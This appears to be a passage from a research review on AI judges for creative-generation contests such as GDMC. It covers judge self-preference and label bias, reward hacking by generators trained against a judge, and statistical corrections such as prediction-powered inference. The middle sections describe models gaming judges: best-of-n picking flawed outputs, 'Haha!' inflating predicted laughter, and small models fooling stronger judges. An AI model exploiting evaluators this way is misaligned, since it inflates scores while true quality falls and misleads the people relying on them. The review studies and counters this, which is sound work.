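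Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that ranks its own story first may be right. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with this by comparing judges from different model families:

self-preference = win rate from the judge in the same family − average win rate from the other judges

If a Gemma judge gives Gemma's writing a win rate of 55 per cent and the other judges give it 51 per cent, the Gemma judge's self-preference is 4 percentage points. On feedback about stories, self-preference was +3.8 points for Gemma, +2.6 for Llama and −2.8 for Qwen, so Qwen gave its own family a lower win rate than the other judges did. The formula treats the other judges as neutral, so it would not detect a preference for machine-written text over human writing if every judge shared it. Tutone and colleagues' judge had this preference.

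Labels showing who made the work can produce a similar bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of written text, so that writing style could not influence the scores. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made each selection. Judges scored a selection higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. GDMC already hides entrants' names from its human judges, and an AI judge needs the same precaution.

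Style is still visible when names are hidden, so a judge might favour writing that resembles its own and is therefore more predictable to it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* tested this on two families of small open models. Training made their own stories more predictable, but increased their preference for predictable stories by less than one percentage point. The psychological-depth study also counts against this explanation. The reasoning model's story was less predictable to Llama 3.1, which the ensemble used for three of the five qualities, in all 60 pairs, but Llama 3.1 still tended to score it higher.

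### Generators trained to please a judge

A developer can train a generator to raise a judge's score, or produce many works and submit the one that scores highest. Either method can change the works so much that the judge's earlier results no longer apply. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a judge's score into three parts:

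judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Training can raise a generator's score by improving quality or by exploiting the judge's bias. A constant bias doesn't change the ranking, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, but a bias towards something the generator can easily produce more of, such as torches in a settlement, can be exploited.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs.

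| Output | How often it appears | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Flawed but attractive to the judge | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The judge would do well in an ordinary test, because it ranks the two common outputs correctly and the flawed one is rare. But if the developer generates several outputs and submits the one with the highest score, the averages would be as follows.

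| Outputs generated | Judge's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Choosing from five outputs helps because the judge usually picks a good one over a mediocre one. With 100 outputs, the flawed output appears at least once in 87 per cent of cases, and the judge always picks it. Choosing from more outputs therefore keeps raising the judge's score even as the true quality falls.

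*DRAGON* (2025) found a milder version of this in music. The researchers trained one version of a music generator to raise an AI judge's aesthetics score, and another to produce music statistically similar to a reference collection. Twenty-one listeners then compared clips from each version with clips from the original generator.

| Version | Wins over the original, by the judge's score | Wins over the original, by listeners' votes |
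|---|---|---|
| Trained on the aesthetics score | 85.2% | 60.2% |
| Trained to resemble reference music | 78.3% | 61.0% |

Training on the judge raised the judge's score by more, but listeners liked the result no better than the other version. Each listener figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the two are effectively equal. Both versions beat the original, so training on the judge did improve the music. The researchers suspect that the generator partly overfitted to the judge. Listeners heard only five seconds of each piece, so they may have missed a difference over a whole song.

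The harm is clearer in image generators. In *GDRO* (2026), training raised the score for legible text in images to its maximum, but the text came to dominate the pictures, and a user study found that the pictures had become worse. The score measured only legibility, so it did not reflect this decline.

Judges trained on general human preferences can miss faults that become common when a generator is trained on rewards. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on several rewards and found duplicated limbs and distorted objects under all of them. Combining two rewards helped only partly. They also gave existing judges 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with such a fault. HPS, a judge trained on human preferences, scored the clean image higher in only 53 per cent of pairs. A separate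 judge for these faults, built from about 200 examples, was right 80 per cent of the time, and adding it to the training improved realism on an automatic test.

Automated judges of humour are also easy to fool. In *Comedic Fool's Gold*, Larson (2026) tested a formula meant to reward surprising but understandable replies. It accepted 12 of 50 witty replies and 13 of 50 replies whose words had been shuffled into nonsense. Another reward used a language model to predict whether an audience would laugh. Adding "Haha!" to a reply typically multiplied the predicted probability of laughter by more than 500. Removing laughter from the text before scoring it stopped most of these tricks, but some emojis still worked. The trained model didn't learn to use these tricks. Its combined score rose, mostly for reasons other than humour, and no people rated its jokes.

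In *SMART*, Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025) trained a piano-music generator on an AI judge's aesthetics score, and 14 listeners rated its pieces higher on average. Too much training made the pieces much less varied. A listener who rates one piece at a time would not notice this, but GDMC's judges might when they score adaptability.

Automatic leaderboards can also be manipulated. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that a small model could learn patterns that fooled much stronger judges.

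### Checking and updating the judge

The most direct remedy is to have people judge a random sample of the works the AI judge is ranking. The September version of the psychological-depth study recommends this kind of check. The weaker people's preferences are, the larger the sample must be. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a preference for one generator, organisers would need about 85 independent votes if the preference is 65 per cent, and about 780 if it is 55 per cent.

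Developers could also check a judge before training a generator on it. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) uses repeated human ratings to predict how much people's ratings of a generator's output would improve if the generator were trained slightly to score higher with a judge.

Another remedy is to retrain the judge on recent works. *HPSv3* (2025) found that PickScore, an older image judge, was 14.2 percentage points less accurate on a newer, broader test set than on an older one. The accuracy of HPSv3, which was trained on wider data, fell by 8.5 points. The newer test may be harder, but PickScore's accuracy fell further. In *HPSv3++* (2026), researchers trained the same image generator once with HPSv3 and once with an updated judge. Twelve people preferred the images from the version trained with the updated judge 77.5 per cent of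 the time.

Large public votes make it possible to retrain a judge often. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a judge trained on about five million votes cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. The developers also added a penalty for known tricks. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) updates the judge while the generator is training, using real reference images as examples of good work. People preferred its results to those of earlier methods about 70 per cent of the time. GDMC has too few entries for either approach, and a retrained judge can still fail on a generator that appears after its last update.

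### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines many AI scores with a small human sample. The human sample measures the AI judge's average error, and the method subtracts that error from the AI scores. For an average score, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula

estimate = (1/*n*) Σ*f*ᵢ − (1/*m*) Σ(*f*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ)

Here *f* is an AI score and *y* is a human score. The first sum covers *n* works that only the AI judge has scored, and the second covers *m* works that have both scores.

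Suppose an AI judge gives 1,000 settlements from one generator an average of 6.2. People score another 40, chosen at random, and the AI judge's scores for those 40 are 0.9 points higher on average than theirs. The corrected estimate is 6.2 − 0.9 = 5.3. It is unbiased even if the AI judge is poor, but its precision depends on how closely the two sets of scores follow each other:

variance = Var(*f*) / *n* + Var(*f* − *y*) / *m*

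Collecting more AI scores reduces only the first term. If the AI judge's error varies a lot between settlements, the second term stays large until people score more settlements.

If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 and correlate at 0.9, their differences have a standard deviation of 0.67, and the standard error of the estimate is √(1.5²/1,000 + 0.67²/40) = 0.12. The 40 human scores alone would give 0.24, and people would have to score 167 settlements to match the combined method. The table gives the equivalent number of human scores for other correlations. Its last column is for PPI++, a later version that, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains, gives a weaker judge less weight.

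| Correlation between AI and human scores | Human scores that 40 are worth, basic method | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 167 | 181 |
| 0.7 | 63 | 76 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 53 |
| 0.3 | 28 | 44 |

When the correlation between the AI judge's scores and human scores is 0.5 or less, the basic method is worse than ignoring the judge. Choosing the best weight for the judge's scores avoids this, but at a correlation of 0.3 it saves only four of 44 human scores. Many of the correlations for stories were near or below 0.3.

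Noise in the human scores also limits how many of them an AI judge can save. Even a noiseless AI judge, whose ceiling against a single GDMC judge is 0.71, would only roughly halve the number of human scores needed.

The same problem affects pairwise votes. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences 68.3 per cent of the time. If votes split evenly and the AI judge had no overall bias, each human vote would contribute a variance of 0.25 without the judge, but 0.32 under the basic method. With the best weight on the judge's verdicts, 100 human votes would give the same precision as at most about 116 without the judge. To improve on this, the paper's method predicts which comparisons the judge will get right and uses its verdicts only on those.

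To rank generators, organisers need a separate sample of human judgements for each one. A pooled sample would give every generator the same correction, so any bias in favour of one of them would remain. The sampled works must also come from the current contest, because a correction based on last year's settlements is valid only if the AI judge's errors have stayed the same.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows how to calculate the number of human ratings a study needs for a given precision. It accepts fully replacing human raters only when the stakes are low and the quality being measured is well defined.

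Collecting 40 human scores for each of five GDMC generators would take 200 visits, or about 33 hours at ten minutes a visit. People would then score 13 times as many settlements per generator as the panel usually sees.
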